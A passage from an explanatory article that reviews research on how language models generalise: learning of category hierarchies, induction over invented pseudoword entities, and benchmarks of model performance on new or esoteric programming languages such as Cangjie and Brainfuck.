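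Their example contains a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The network learns about them through a series of distinctions: what all four have in common, then animals against plants, then birds against fish and trees against flowers. Its prediction is a sum over these distinctions:

prediction(thing, property) = Σ aₖ(t) · uₖ(property) · vₖ(thing)

Here vₖ gives the position of the thing on distinction k, such as far towards the animal side. The factor uₖ gives how strongly the property goes with that side. The factor aₖ(t) gives how much of the distinction the network has learned by time t, and it rises from almost zero to a final strength sₖ. The time this takes is approximately

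t ≈ (τ / sₖ) · ln(sₖ / ε)

where τ sets the pace of learning and ε is the small starting value. A broad distinction has a large strength s because it accounts for more of the data, so the network learns it sooner.

The consequences are easiest to see in a tidy version of the example. Suppose that all four things grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each thing has one property of its own, which for the canary is flying. The fully trained network arrives at its prediction of whether a salmon can fly as follows:

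| Distinction | Contribution to "a salmon can fly" |
|---|---|
| What all four things share | +0.25 |
| Animals against plants | +0.25 |
| Birds against fish | −0.50 |
| Trees against flowers | 0 |
| Total | 0 |

The network learns the top two rows first. Until it learns the difference between birds and fish, it predicts 0.5 for whether a salmon can fly. Half the animals in the data can fly, so the network is applying the default for animals. The training data never pairs salmon with flying, and the error disappears with further training. In the simplified version, the distinction between animals and plants is √3 times as strong as the one between birds and fish, so the second takes about 1.7 times as long to learn, ignoring the logarithm.

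By the same reasoning, a network should learn what birds have in common before it learns what sets penguins apart, and it may never learn the distinctive properties of a rare thing. The theory also explains why membership and similarity are hard to separate. In this network, belonging to a category means being close to its other members on the relevant distinctions, and typical members lie further along those distinctions.

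A category needs enough evidence before a network can learn it at all. Saxe and colleagues express this for a simple case, in which K_o of the N_o things in the data tend to share K_f of the N_f properties:

C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] · K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f)

A member of the category has each shared property with probability p, and properties occur elsewhere with probability q. The network learns the category only if C is greater than 1. A small group can meet this requirement. For example, when the expression in square brackets equals 1, a group of 40 things sharing 40 properties, among 1,000 things and 1,600 properties, gives C = 1,600 / 1,265 ≈ 1.26.

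### A family tree of invented words

Language models are far more complicated than this network, and they learn from sentences instead of lists of properties. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) tested whether the theory still applies to them, and whether a model develops property induction just by predicting the next token. With real animals, they could not have distinguished induction from memory, so they invented both the things and the properties.

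Their tree has eight entities at the ends of its branches, grouped into four pairs, with two pairs in each half of the tree. Two properties belong to all eight entities, two more to each half, and two more to each pair. The members of a pair therefore share six properties, entities from different pairs in the same half share four, and entities from different halves share two.

The names and properties are pseudowords, and a typical fact is that *bisder chubbles bragely*. No sentence mentions a category, so a model can learn the tree only from which entities share properties.

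To measure induction, the researchers gave one entity (*bisder* in this example) an extra property and never mentioned that property with its partner, *ruper*. As a control, they gave each of the other six entities its own extra property. If the model has learned the tree, it should assign a higher probability to *ruper* having *bisder*'s extra property than to it having the other six extra properties.

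They put these facts into the ordinary training of models from the Pythia and OLMo 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The main experiments used a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion. Training continued from a partly trained version for 10,000 steps. In the first 5,000 steps, each batch had 28 text sequences from the model's usual data and 4 with invented facts, which made up about 2 to 4 percent of the tokens. The facts appeared in 30 sentence patterns, and 10 of the 12 patterns in the test were new to the model.

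The *induction advantage* measures how much the model favours the partner's property:

advantage = (1/|F|) · Σ over f [ log p(P | f(E)) − (1/|C|) · Σ over i log p(Cᵢ | f(E)) ]

E is the target entity, P is its partner's extra property, and C₁ to C₆ are the controls. F is the set of sentence patterns, and f(E) is one pattern with the target's name filled in. To keep the comparison fair, the candidate properties share a verb and differ only in the adverb, such as *bragely* or *rourly*, and the adverbs have the same number of tokens.

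This example uses invented numbers and only two sentence patterns. In the first pattern, the model assigns a probability of 0.10 to the partner's property and 0.02 to each control, so the difference in natural logarithms is ln 5 ≈ 1.61. In the second, the probabilities are 0.06 and 0.02, and the difference is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The advantage is the average of the two differences, about 1.35, which means the partner's property is nearly four times as likely as a control under the model. An advantage of zero would mean that the grouping made no difference.

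Both main models gave the partner's property clearly higher probabilities than the controls, though lower than the facts they had seen. Models trained without the shared properties gave the partner's property no higher probability than the controls. This is the most important comparison in the study because it rules out explanations based on the sound of the names or on how often the extra properties appeared.

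### The tree inside the model

The theory of Saxe and colleagues predicts that the more of the tree two entities share, the more similar their representations will be. Sobotka and colleagues found this pattern in both models. They then tried to rebuild the tree by grouping the layer 8 representations at the last token of each name. The result matched the true tree exactly for OLMo 2 and almost exactly for Pythia. The same method failed on the models before they were exposed to the invented facts.

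The method always joins groups in equal pairs, so the rebuilt tree would be balanced regardless of the data. The specific pairings are more informative. Eight entities can be arranged in a balanced tree in 315 ways, so an exact match is unlikely to be luck, although the published trees come from a single run.

The advantage was generally stronger in models that had received more ordinary training before the experiment, even though that training had nothing to do with the tree. It was weaker in larger models. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, had the strongest advantage in its family, and the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model had a stronger advantage than the 7-billion-parameter one.

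Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model gains little from grouping the entities because it can memorise each fact quickly, while a small model memorises more slowly and gains more from using what the entities have in common. In support of this, the larger Pythia models memorised the facts sooner, and their advantage was lower in the first 1,000 steps.

This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't show that a larger commercial model will borrow less. Each model kept the learning rate of its original training, so the models differed in more than size. They were also all trained on the same amount of invented text, whereas developers normally give larger models more data.

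A weaker advantage also may not be a fault. Sobotka and colleagues call induction correct when it follows the tree, but no sentence in the training text indicates whether *ruper* chubbles bragely. Each of the seven extra properties occurs with exactly one entity, so a model could reasonably treat them as individual, like a person's name, and not extend them to a partner.

### New groupings and contrary prompts

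A model may have to learn that familiar things now belong to different groups. Sobotka and colleagues trained models on a tree that grouped eight names, then on another that grouped the same names differently. The models gradually lost the old grouping, but they learned the new one less well than models that had never seen the old one. Even without a competing tree, the models forgot both the facts and the grouping within a few hundred steps of ordinary training once the invented sentences stopped.

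A prompt changed the models' behaviour much more easily. The researchers trained two 1-billion-parameter models only on the shared properties and introduced the extra ones in the prompt. After several repetitions, the models extended the new property to the partner and favoured the partner over the controls. They used a grouping from their weights to reason about a property absent from their training data.

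In another test, the prompt repeatedly listed properties that implied a different grouping from the one in the models' weights. As the repetitions increased, the models switched to the prompt's grouping. A user can therefore correct an outdated grouping without retraining the model, but a misleading prompt can also override a correct one.

The study's prompt experiments are the closest to describing Velk to a model. In the rest of the study, the entities are not strictly unseen, because the model was trained on many sentences about them and lacks only one fact about the target. COMPS comes closer to testing an unseen entity, since the wug exists only in the prompt.

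The tree is also much tidier than real knowledge. It has no overlapping groups and no exceptions, such as penguins, which are birds but can't fly. Sobotka and colleagues expect a larger or messier tree to weaken the effect without reversing it, but they have not tested this. The exposure was also unusually heavy, with invented facts in every batch. When they trained the small Pythia model with its original batch size of 1,024 sequences, the invented facts fell to about 0.1 percent of the tokens. The order of the results stayed the same, though the model learned the grouping more slowly.

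Sobotka and colleagues cite 2024 work by Han and others that found broadly human-like patterns of induction in two larger models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those tests used real things, so the models may have relied partly on facts they already knew.

### Properties that transfer and properties that do not

Rodriguez and colleagues point out another limitation of invented properties. Nobody can tell whether "daxable" describes anatomy or behaviour, and this makes a great difference to whether people extend a property to something new.

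Heit describes an experiment he ran with Rubinstein about chickens, tigers and hawks. People extended an anatomical property, a liver with two chambers, to hawks more readily from chickens than from tigers. But they extended a preference for feeding at night more readily from tigers, which hunt as hawks do. The animal they generalized from more readily therefore depended on the property. Ross and Murphy found a similar pattern with food. People treated a bagel as a kind of bread when the question was about its biochemistry, and as a breakfast food when it was about the situations in which people eat it.

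Some properties hardly carry over to new things. When four-year-olds learned that something had pectin inside, they extended this to related things, but they answered at random when the property was a little scratch. How much a property varies within a group also matters. When adults heard that one sample of "floridium", an invented substance, conducted electricity, they concluded that nearly all floridium did, but they did not conclude from one obese member of an invented tribe that the rest were obese.

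A less similar example is sometimes more convincing. People were more willing to believe that German shepherds can bite through barbed wire after hearing that poodles can than after hearing that Dobermans can. They were probably reasoning about the cause of the property, since a stronger dog should be able to do whatever a weaker one can.

These findings suggest that a property transfers well if almost every known member of the category has it and the category is the right one for that kind of property. In the category formula from the previous section, the attribute's frequency within the category should be close to 0 or 1. Velk's order of arithmetic meets this condition, but its list numbering does not, because similar languages differ on it.

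Details that belong to one thing alone, such as a release year or an inventor's name, don't carry over at all. Exceptions like the flightless penguin are harder to spot, because a model that relies on the category will confidently give the wrong answer. Errors are also hard to spot when two things do resemble each other, but not in the property being asked about, as with the drug names antazoline and naphazoline.

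People take the kind of property into account from an early age, but COMPS, the similarity study and *Latent Taxonomies* do not test whether language models do. To test this, a researcher could tell a model that a wug has the anatomy of a chicken and hunts like a tiger, then ask about its liver and its feeding times. A model that based both answers on the same animal would get one wrong.

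## What goes wrong in a new programming language that resembles known ones?

Coding errors are easier to study than most other errors because a machine can check for them. A *compiler*, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. Tests then show whether the accepted code gives the right results.

ThonPy, a fictional language, was a forerunner of Velk. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) told models that ThonPy was identical to Python except that its lists start at 1. MATLAB and R also count from 1, so only the combination of this rule with the rest of Python was new.

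Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether models had learned to run programs in general, or only under Python's usual rules. They write a task as a function f_w that turns an input x into the correct output, where w stands for the rules in force. The prompt states both the task and the rules, and the model's answer is

h(f, w, x) = the y that maximises P(y | task f with input x, rules w)

In the Velk example with `scores[1]`, x stays the same and only the correct output changes. If both versions are equally hard, a drop in accuracy shows how much the model depends on the usual rules.

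A model could also fail because it ignored the instruction about list numbering. To check for this, the researchers asked a much simpler question about the same rule, such as which item a single index refers to. A model that answers correctly but fails on a longer program has understood the rule but not applied it throughout.

The study tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 on eleven tasks with altered rules. Besides ThonPy, these included addition in base 9 and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. The models beat chance on most tasks but did consistently and substantially worse than under the usual rules. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general skill but often relied on procedures tied to the usual rules.

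These models date from 2023. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reuses the exercise, asking for a function's output first with list positions counted from 0, then from 1. Current models write out much longer chains of reasoning and may handle a single changed rule with little loss of accuracy, but a real new language changes many rules at once.

### Cangjie and its benchmark

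Huawei released Cangjie in June 2024 as a language for writing apps for its operating system, HarmonyOS. Cangjie is *statically typed*, which means before a program runs, the compiler checks that each value is of the expected kind, such as a whole number or text.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?*, built a test called CangjieBench by translating 248 Python problems into Cangjie by hand. Of these, 164 come from HumanEval, a well-known set of short functions, and 84 come from ClassEval, where each problem asks for a whole class, a group of functions that share data. The researchers left out 16 ClassEval problems that depend on Python libraries with no Cangjie equivalent. They also rewrote every Python fragment in the problem descriptions as Cangjie, so that models could not copy Python from the descriptions.

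The researchers tested six models: DeepSeek-V3, ERNIE-4.5, Kimi-K2, Qwen3, Qwen3-Coder and GPT-5. These models had probably seen little Cangjie code, but some was public before the study, so the language was not strictly unseen. The researchers left out models with fewer than 200 billion parameters because they solved almost nothing in trial runs.

Under *direct generation*, a model received only the problem. Cheng and colleagues compared this with four kinds of help:

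- a syntax sheet of 2,146 tokens that summarises Cangjie's grammar under 20 headings
- passages that a search tool retrieved from the official documentation
- pieces of public Cangjie code that the same tool retrieved
- an *agent*, software that lets the model read documentation, run the compiler and revise its code over many turns

The *compile rate* is the share of programs that the compiler accepts, and the *pass rate* is the share that also pass every test. The table gives both rates for programs written from a description alone, with one attempt per problem.

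| Model | Direct: compile rate | Direct: pass rate | With sheet: compile rate | With sheet: pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.4% | 2.0% | 37.1% | 30.2% |
| ERNIE-4.5 | 2.8% | 2.0% | 26.6% | 24.6% |
| Kimi-K2 | 18.1% | 15.3% | 48.8% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3 | 3.2% | 2.8% | 45.6% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 3.2% | 2.8% | 39.1% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5 | 5.2% | 4.8% | 58.1% | 50.4% |

Programs that compiled were usually correct. GPT-5's percentages without help correspond to 13 accepted programs, and 12 passed. With the sheet, the compiler accepted 144, and 125 passed. Cheng and colleagues infer that the models have learned the algorithms but cannot write them in a form that the compiler accepts. This is plausible, although the accepted programs may have been for the easier problems. HumanEval dates from 2021, so the models may also have memorized its Python solutions.

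A compile rate of 5 percent doesn't mean that a model gets most of the language wrong, because one wrong form can make the compiler reject a whole program. Suppose that a program needs n forms specific to Cangjie, and that the model gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others. Then

compile rate ≈ qⁿ

If n is 20, a number chosen for illustration, GPT-5's compile rate of 5.2 percent corresponds to a q of about 0.86, and its rate of 58.1 percent with the sheet corresponds to a q of about 0.97. Real mistakes are not independent, since a model that writes one loop in Python style will probably write the next one that way too. Still, in this formula a moderate improvement in each form can raise the compile rate elevenfold.

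### What the models borrow

Under direct generation, 83.9 percent of the failed programs contained *foreign syntax*, meaning code forms that belong to another language and that the Cangjie compiler rejects. Some used `for i in range(n)` or `if x > 0:` from Python, or `|acc, x|`, which begins an unnamed function in Rust. Others used forms from Java or Swift.

The function below counts how many of the wanted numbers are in stock. It is an illustration built from forms that appear in working Cangjie programs in *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

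```
import std.collection.*

func count_present(wanted: Array<Int64>, stock: Array<Int64>): Int64 {
    let known = HashSet<Int64>(stock)
    var count = 0
    for (i in 0..wanted.size) {
        if (known.contains(wanted[i])) {
            count++
        }
    }
    return count
}
```

A model that borrows from familiar languages might write this instead:

```
func count_present(wanted: Array<int>, stock: Array<int>): int {
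    let known = set(stock)
    let count = 0
    for i in range(len(wanted)) {
        if wanted[i] in known {
            count++
        }
    }
    return count
}
```

The algorithm and control flow are correct. The function collects the stock in a set, goes through the wanted numbers one by one, and adds 1 for each match. Counting from 0 is also correct, because Cangjie numbers its arrays as Python does. The errors are in the details:

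| Part | Borrowed form | Cangjie form | Familiar from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type name | `int` | `Int64` | Python, Java |
| Variable that changes | `let count` | `var count` | JavaScript |
| Loop | `for i in range(len(wanted))` | `for (i in 0..wanted.size)` | Python |
| Condition | `if wanted[i] in known` | `if (known.contains(wanted[i]))` | Python |
| Library call | `set(stock)` | `HashSet<Int64>(stock)`, with an import line | Python |

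The `let` error concerns *mutability*, whether a program can change a variable's value after setting it. In JavaScript, a variable declared with `let` can be changed, but in Cangjie it must be declared with `var`.

The correct forms also resemble existing ones, but from several languages. Cangjie uses `func`, `let` and `var` much as Swift does, writes the range `0..n` as Rust does, and, like Java, puts parentheses around conditions. A model that copied all its syntax from one of these languages would get some forms wrong.

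Cangjie's compiler would catch all the errors in this example, whereas in ThonPy or Velk a wrong index can run without an error. Cangjie's strictness therefore makes the models look worse on the first attempt, but it exposes mistakes that could go unnoticed in the other two languages.

### How the syntax sheet changes the errors

Cheng and colleagues sorted the failures into seven categories. They derived six by reading 788 of GPT-5's failed programs and later added one for programs that ran out of time. Two other language models then labelled every failure in the study. Their labels were the same in about 99 percent of cases and almost always matched the manual labels.

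This table covers programs written from a description alone and pools all the models that used each method.

| Category | Direct | Syntax sheet | Retrieved code | Retrieved documentation | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign syntax | 83.9% | 30.0% | 56.6% | 60.9% | 46.1% |
| Missing or misused library function | 12.4% | 34.6% | 32.5% | 26.4% | 30.0% |
| Wrong type or mutability | 2.6% | 16.3% | 8.2% | 4.6% | 13.3% |
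| Duplicate definition | 0.0% | 8.9% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Crash while running | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Wrong result | 0.6% | 9.2% | 2.0% | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Timeout | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Number of failures | 1,414 | 944 | 1,229 | 1,238 | 647 |

With the sheet, foreign syntax errors fell from about 1,190 to 280, while library errors rose from about 175 to 330. The rise probably comes from library errors that the syntax errors had hidden, not from the sheet making the models worse at library calls. Each failed program is labeled only by the first failure observed, so a program like the faulty `count_present` counts as foreign syntax even though it also misuses the library.

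Retrieval helped less than the sheet. Averaged over problems with and without a Python solution, GPT-5 passed 44.2 percent with the sheet, 33.7 percent with retrieved code and 25.2 percent with retrieved documentation. The search tool matched words, but a problem description often shares few words with the page that would help. For a problem about the beginnings of a string, the tool returned documentation on lists instead of string slicing. The model then called `substring`, which Cangjie doesn't have.

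Cheng and colleagues conclude that correcting a model's grammar matters more than supplying example code, but their search method may explain part of the difference. Shen and colleagues searched the documentation by meaning, with up to five queries per problem, and raised DeepSeek-V3.2's pass rate from 3.2 to 40.0 percent on 155 adapted HumanEval problems. In the CangjieBench study, retrieved documentation raised the older DeepSeek-V3's pass rate from 2.4 to 27.4 percent on 164 HumanEval problems. The comparison is only approximate because the models and the language versions differ.

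Examples in the prompt can help when someone has chosen and checked them. In 2025, *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* tested models on several obscure languages, including Pyth, a very terse relative of Python, and Minipy. Models wrote solutions, people checked them by hand, and the correct ones went into later prompts as examples. Accuracy rose from 16.67 to 30.82 percent on Pyth and from 51 to 65 percent on Minipy. The two languages were tested on different sets of problems, so these results do not show that Minipy is easier.

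A model had already written all the code in these examples, and humans only identified which solutions were correct. The gain may therefore come largely from steering the model towards forms it sometimes produced anyway. The Pyth examples came from the same problem set used to measure the improvement, so the gain on unrelated problems could be smaller.

### When a Python solution lowers the compile rate

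A team moving an existing program to Cangjie already has a working version in another language. Cheng and colleagues tested this situation by repeating every problem with a correct Python solution in the prompt. The solution shows what the program should do, so it ought to make the task easier.

When GPT-5 had the syntax sheet, adding the Python solution made its results worse. On the 164 HumanEval problems, its compile rate fell from 67.1 to 45.1 percent and its pass rate from 64.0 to 44.5 percent. Over all 248 problems, its compile rate fell from 58.1 to 40.3 percent. This is *negative transfer*, a drop in performance caused by applying knowledge of a similar case that does not fit. The other five models' overall compile rates also fell, by 0.4 to 9.3 points.

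Without the sheet, the Python solution slightly raised GPT-5's overall compile rate, from 5.2 to 6.9 percent. Cheng and colleagues explain that the Python solution gives a model with no Cangjie material a structure to follow, but draws a model that has the sheet away from it. Another, simpler reason for part of the difference is that a compile rate of 5 percent can't fall much.

When the six models were given the Python solution along with the sheet, their failures labelled as library errors rose from about 330 to 420, while those labelled as foreign syntax fell slightly, from about 280 to 270. Most of the added errors seem to come from Python function names that Cangjie lacks. Cheng and colleagues attribute GPT-5's fall to syntax, which may still be true because these counts combine all six models.

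The Python solution improved the content of the programs. Among those that compiled with the sheet, about 94 percent passed when the prompt included Python, compared with 86 percent when it did not. The benefit was clearer in the agent results. On the ClassEval problems, the Python solution raised the GPT-5 agent's pass rate from 32.1 to 58.3 percent, although its compile rate fell from 67.9 to 65.5 percent.

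A program in a familiar language can thus lead a model to write code with the right behaviour but the wrong syntax. This resembles knowledge overshadowing, in which a common association displaces a rarer one, except that here the competing material comes from the prompt. An agent can compile its first draft and then remove the Python syntax, but a model with a single attempt has to get the syntax right the first time.

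### Learning from the compiler, and what it costs

GPT-5 running as an agent in OpenAI's Codex CLI, a command-line coding tool, had the highest pass rates on CangjieBench, 66.9 percent when working from descriptions and 77.0 percent when given Python solutions. Weaker models gained less from running as agents. The Kimi-K2 agent had a pass rate of 31.9 percent from descriptions, and the two Qwen3-Coder agents had 21.4 and 19.0 percent. All three did worse than the same models given the syntax sheet.

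Agents also use many more tokens. Qwen3-Coder used about 1,000 tokens per problem under direct generation and 3,300 with the sheet. It used about 35,000 in one agent tool and more than 220,000 in another, mostly to read documentation and earlier turns.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 would solve more problems if it spent the same tokens on repeated attempts. They gave it the sheet and had it write ten programs for each HumanEval problem, using about 46,000 tokens per problem. At least one of the ten passed for 96.3 percent of the problems. The agent used about 392,000 tokens and passed 84.8 percent.

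This comparison favours repeated attempts, because the agent had to give a single answer and a user without tests wouldn't know which of the ten programs to keep. It still shows that GPT-5 could often write correct Cangjie even when its first program failed. A single attempt with the sheet had passed only 64.0 percent.

Shen and colleagues designed an agent specifically for learning a language during a task. It can browse the table of contents of the documentation, search by meaning, look up a type, run a piece of code and submit a solution to a set of public tests. Separate private tests decide the final score. The agent has at most 15 turns per problem. These are its pass rates on the 155 adapted HumanEval problems:

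| Model | No help | One round of search | Up to five rounds | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.23% | 40.00% | 47.10% | 63.23% |
| Qwen3-Max | 7.74% | 46.45% | 52.90% | 73.55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.16% | 59.35% | 65.81% | 81.94% |

Claude's result without help is hard to reconcile with Shen and colleagues' claim that even advanced models have had minimal exposure to Cangjie. Claude may have seen more of the language in training, or it may borrow more accurately from similar languages. It is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

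In one successful run, Qwen3-Max used feedback to correct an assumption carried over from another language. The model searched for how to split a string and convert text to a number, then wrote a complete function and received an error about an *Option*, Cangjie's way of marking a value that may be absent. Python's conversion function returns a plain number or stops with an error, so code that treats Cangjie's function the same way will handle the result wrongly. The model fixed this after further searches, but the next version failed because it lacked an import line. The model added the line and succeeded on turn 12.

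Without the tools for running and submitting code, Qwen3-Max's pass rate fell from 73.55 to 53.55 percent, about the same as with five rounds of search. The researchers conclude that an agent cannot master a language only by reading about it. But their experiment removed compiler messages and public test results together, so some of the drop may be due to missing information about the problem rather than about Cangjie.

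Shen and colleagues also asked models to repair 32 Cangjie programs, each of which compiled but contained one bug. Without help, DeepSeek-V3.2 fixed 56 percent, far more than it could write from scratch. But only 72 percent of the programs still compiled after its repairs. In the other 9, the model had introduced code that the compiler rejected, even though it had a nearly correct Cangjie program to copy.

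Developers can instead train a model on the new language. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained to translate Java to Cangjie, was tested on 165 problems. 85.45 percent of its translations compiled, a higher share than for any of the three agents, but only 61.21 percent were correct, compared with 64.24 to 76.36 percent for the agents. The trained model was better at writing valid Cangjie than at preserving what the programs did, whereas the untrained models in the CangjieBench study had more trouble writing valid Cangjie.

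### Reading a language without being able to write it

A model may understand a language it cannot write. *Unraveling the Potential of Large Language Models in Code Translation* (Tao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested translation between Python and 13 other languages. Two of the model families tested, StarCoderBase and CodeGen2.5, were trained on a code collection that contained no Swift.

| StarCoderBase-15B | Into Python | From Python |
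|---|---|---|
| Swift | 80.49% | 34.15% |
| Average of all 13 languages | 76.27% | 58.44% |

Python is easy for these models to write, so a high score for translating into Python means less than how that score compares with the average across languages. StarCoderBase had not trained on Swift code, yet it translated Swift into Python slightly better than it translated the average language. Its score for writing Swift, however, was 24 points below average. The smaller StarCoderBase and CodeGen2.5 models showed a similar gap.

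A model reading Swift only needs to preserve the code's meaning, so approximate knowledge can be enough. Even if it has never seen Swift, it can often work out a loop from its resemblance to loops in other languages. To write Swift, it needs the exact form each time. The prompt also gave the model the first line of the Swift function and two sample translations, so it had some help in reaching 34 percent. Tao and colleagues found that supplying this first line improved translation considerably, which is consistent with the benefit of the Cangjie syntax sheet.

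Additional training on Python can make a model worse at writing other languages. A version of CodeGen2.5 given this training scored 24.30 percent on average when translating from Python, compared with 59.33 percent for the original. Its average for translating into Python fell much less, from 72.61 to 68.43 percent. The model may have forgotten the other languages, or its stronger tendency to write Python may have interfered, but the scores don't show which.

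### Which similarities help

If models borrow from related languages, it should matter which languages are in their training data. Yun, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Language Boundaries*, tried to measure how closely programming languages are related. They had GPT-4o write 100 short pieces of code for each of 21 features, such as loops and variable definitions, in each of 19 languages. They used another model to turn the code into lists of numbers, then grouped the languages by similarity into six families. One family contains C, C++, Java and Swift, and another contains Python, Visual Basic and AppleScript. Go was the most similar to the other languages on average.

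Yun and colleagues then tested whether the families predict how well training on one language transfers to another. They trained StarCoderBase further on either Java or Python and measured its performance on less common languages. Java helped more with Swift and Kotlin, and Python helped more with AppleScript. For example, Java training improved the score for summarising Swift code by 19.83 percent.

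Both kinds of training helped with all four languages tested, including Haskell, which resembles neither Java nor Python, so some of the gain probably came from practising the task itself. The two tasks, describing code and finding code that matches a description, depend on reading code, so the experiment does not show that knowing Java would help a model write correct Swift or Cangjie.

The idea that models connect programming languages through a central one, called a *pivot*, has not held up well. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, looked for a pivot and found two flaws in earlier measurements. Even unrelated pieces of code had similarity scores of at least 0.74, on a scale where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction. Program length also affected the scores, and average solutions ranged from about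 280 characters in Python to 1,700 in Rust.

After correcting for both, Diera and colleagues found no language that was central in all three models they studied. Python and Ruby were consistently close to each other, but C and C++ formed a close pair in only two of the models. When they used one language's representations as an intermediate step for matching programs in two others, PHP, C++, JavaScript, Ruby and Java worked about equally well. Ruby and Python worked best for matching English descriptions to programs.

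This may help explain why Python forms appear in Cangjie programs even though much of Cangjie's grammar looks more like Swift or Rust. Users usually describe the task in English, and Python's representations are closer to English than those of most other languages. Python is also very common in training data. Diera and colleagues cite Moumoula and others (2026), who blame this abundance for models drifting into Python even when a user has asked for another language, and who therefore call Python a "universal attractor".

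The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The three models have at most 7 billion parameters, Cangjie was not among the languages tested, and similar representations do not prove that a model uses one language to write another. Cheng and colleagues also count all foreign syntax as one category, whether it comes from Python, Java, Rust or Swift. Separate counts for each language would show whether the foreign syntax comes mainly from the languages most like Cangjie or from those the models write best.

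## What happens when a programming language resembles nothing familiar?

Cangjie takes most of its forms from well-known languages, so a model that guesses from those languages gets many details right. The same guesses are nearly useless in an *esoteric* programming language, one that somebody designed as a puzzle or a joke. EsoLang-Bench, the test for which Sharma and Chopra counted GitHub repositories, uses five such languages:

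- Brainfuck: eight punctuation marks change the numbers in a row of memory cells.
- Befunge-98: the code sits on a two-dimensional grid, and arrows in it send execution left, right, up or down.
- Whitespace: only spaces, tabs and line breaks have a meaning.
- Unlambda: there are no variables, and even arithmetic consists of applying functions to other functions.
- Shakespeare: a program reads like a play whose characters are the variables. A noun is worth 1 or −1 and each adjective doubles it, so "a big big cat" is 4.

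Each of them can in principle express any program that Python can.

These languages are scarce in training data but probably not absent from it. A model that scores poorly in them should do no better in an equally awkward language missing from its training data. A high score is weaker evidence about unseen languages, since the model may remember some Brainfuck. The prompts in the two studies below also explain the language, so the studies test how well a model applies rules it has just read, not what it would guess without them.

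### Eleven characters of Brainfuck

In Brainfuck, `>` and `<` move to the next or previous cell, and `+` and `-` change the number in the current cell by 1. A comma reads one character of input and a full stop prints one. Square brackets enclose a loop that repeats until the current cell is 0. A cell stores a character as its code number, which is 53 for the digit "5" and 32 for a space.

Sharma and Chopra show this program as a model's first attempt at reading two numbers and printing their sum:

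```
,>,[<+>-]<.
```

Under the rules of the language, the input `5 7` has the following effect:

| Code | What happens | First cell | Second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| `,` | Reads "5" | 53 | 0 |
| `>,` | Moves right and reads the space | 53 | 32 |
| `[<+>-]` | Adds 1 to the first cell and takes 1 from the second, 32 times | 85 | 0 |
| `<.` | Moves left and prints the character with code 85 | 85 | 0 |

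The program prints the letter U instead of 12. (The paper's trace lists a different wrong character, which does not follow from the rules.) The loop in the middle adds correctly, but the program uses the comma as if it read a whole number, as input commands in many other languages do.

A correct program has to skip the space, subtract 48 from each digit's code, add, split the total into digits and turn each digit back into a character. It also has to store every number digit by digit, because one of the problem's tests adds 999 and 1, and a cell cannot hold a number above 255. Another test adds −50 and −25, so the program has to handle negative numbers too.

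### Scores close to zero

EsoLang-Bench has 80 problems in four tiers of 20. The easiest tier includes adding two numbers, and the hardest includes finding the longest rising sequence in a list. A program solves a problem only if it passes all six tests. The researchers tested GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. The prompt contained 80 to 140 lines of documentation with the commands, sample code and common mistakes.

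GPT-5.4 and Gemini solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript, and Qwen and Kimi missed one in each language. In the esoteric languages, scores ranged from 0 to 11.2 percent, and no model solved any problem above the easiest tier with any method.

Adding three solved examples to the prompt barely helped. Sharma and Chopra put the average gain at 0.8 percentage points, but the scores in their table come to 26 of 2,000 problems solved without examples and 31 with them, a gain of 0.25 points. Examples had helped much more in Pyth. Sharma and Chopra attribute the difference to Pyth being close enough to Python for examples to connect the two, while their five languages work on entirely different principles.

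The examples may have contained some of the answers. The paper says the examples reveal no solutions, but its appendix lists three of the 80 problems as the examples for each language. If the models were given those solutions while attempting the same problems, they could have scored 3.8 percent by copying. Yet no model solved any of the problems in Whitespace.

Feedback worked better. The researchers ran each program on the six tests, showed the model its output beside the expected output, and let it revise the program up to five times. GPT-5.4 went from solving 2 problems to 5 in Brainfuck and from 2 to 9 in Befunge-98, the highest score in the study. Adding a second model to comment on the failures did not improve the results. Eight independent attempts at each problem, without feedback, also made little difference, and GPT-5.4 solved only 8.8 percent of the Befunge-98 problems at least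 once.

Sharma and Chopra conclude that the models had reached "a real capability ceiling", and that unfamiliarity with the languages held them back whatever revision method they used.

### Programs that do not run and programs that run wrongly

When given no examples, GPT-5.4 fails in two patterns. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the interpreter (the program that runs the code) rejected only 15 to 20 percent of its attempts, while another 35 to 60 percent ran but gave a wrong result. The model typically chose a suitable method but moved to the wrong memory cell or sent execution the wrong way at a branch.

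In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70 to 100 percent of the attempts failed before they could run. Shakespeare programs let characters speak before introducing them. Whitespace programs contained visible text, such as code block markers followed by an English sentence, even when the model was explicitly told to output only spaces, tabs and line breaks. The model seems to have formatted its output like a usual answer containing code, which makes a Whitespace program fail.

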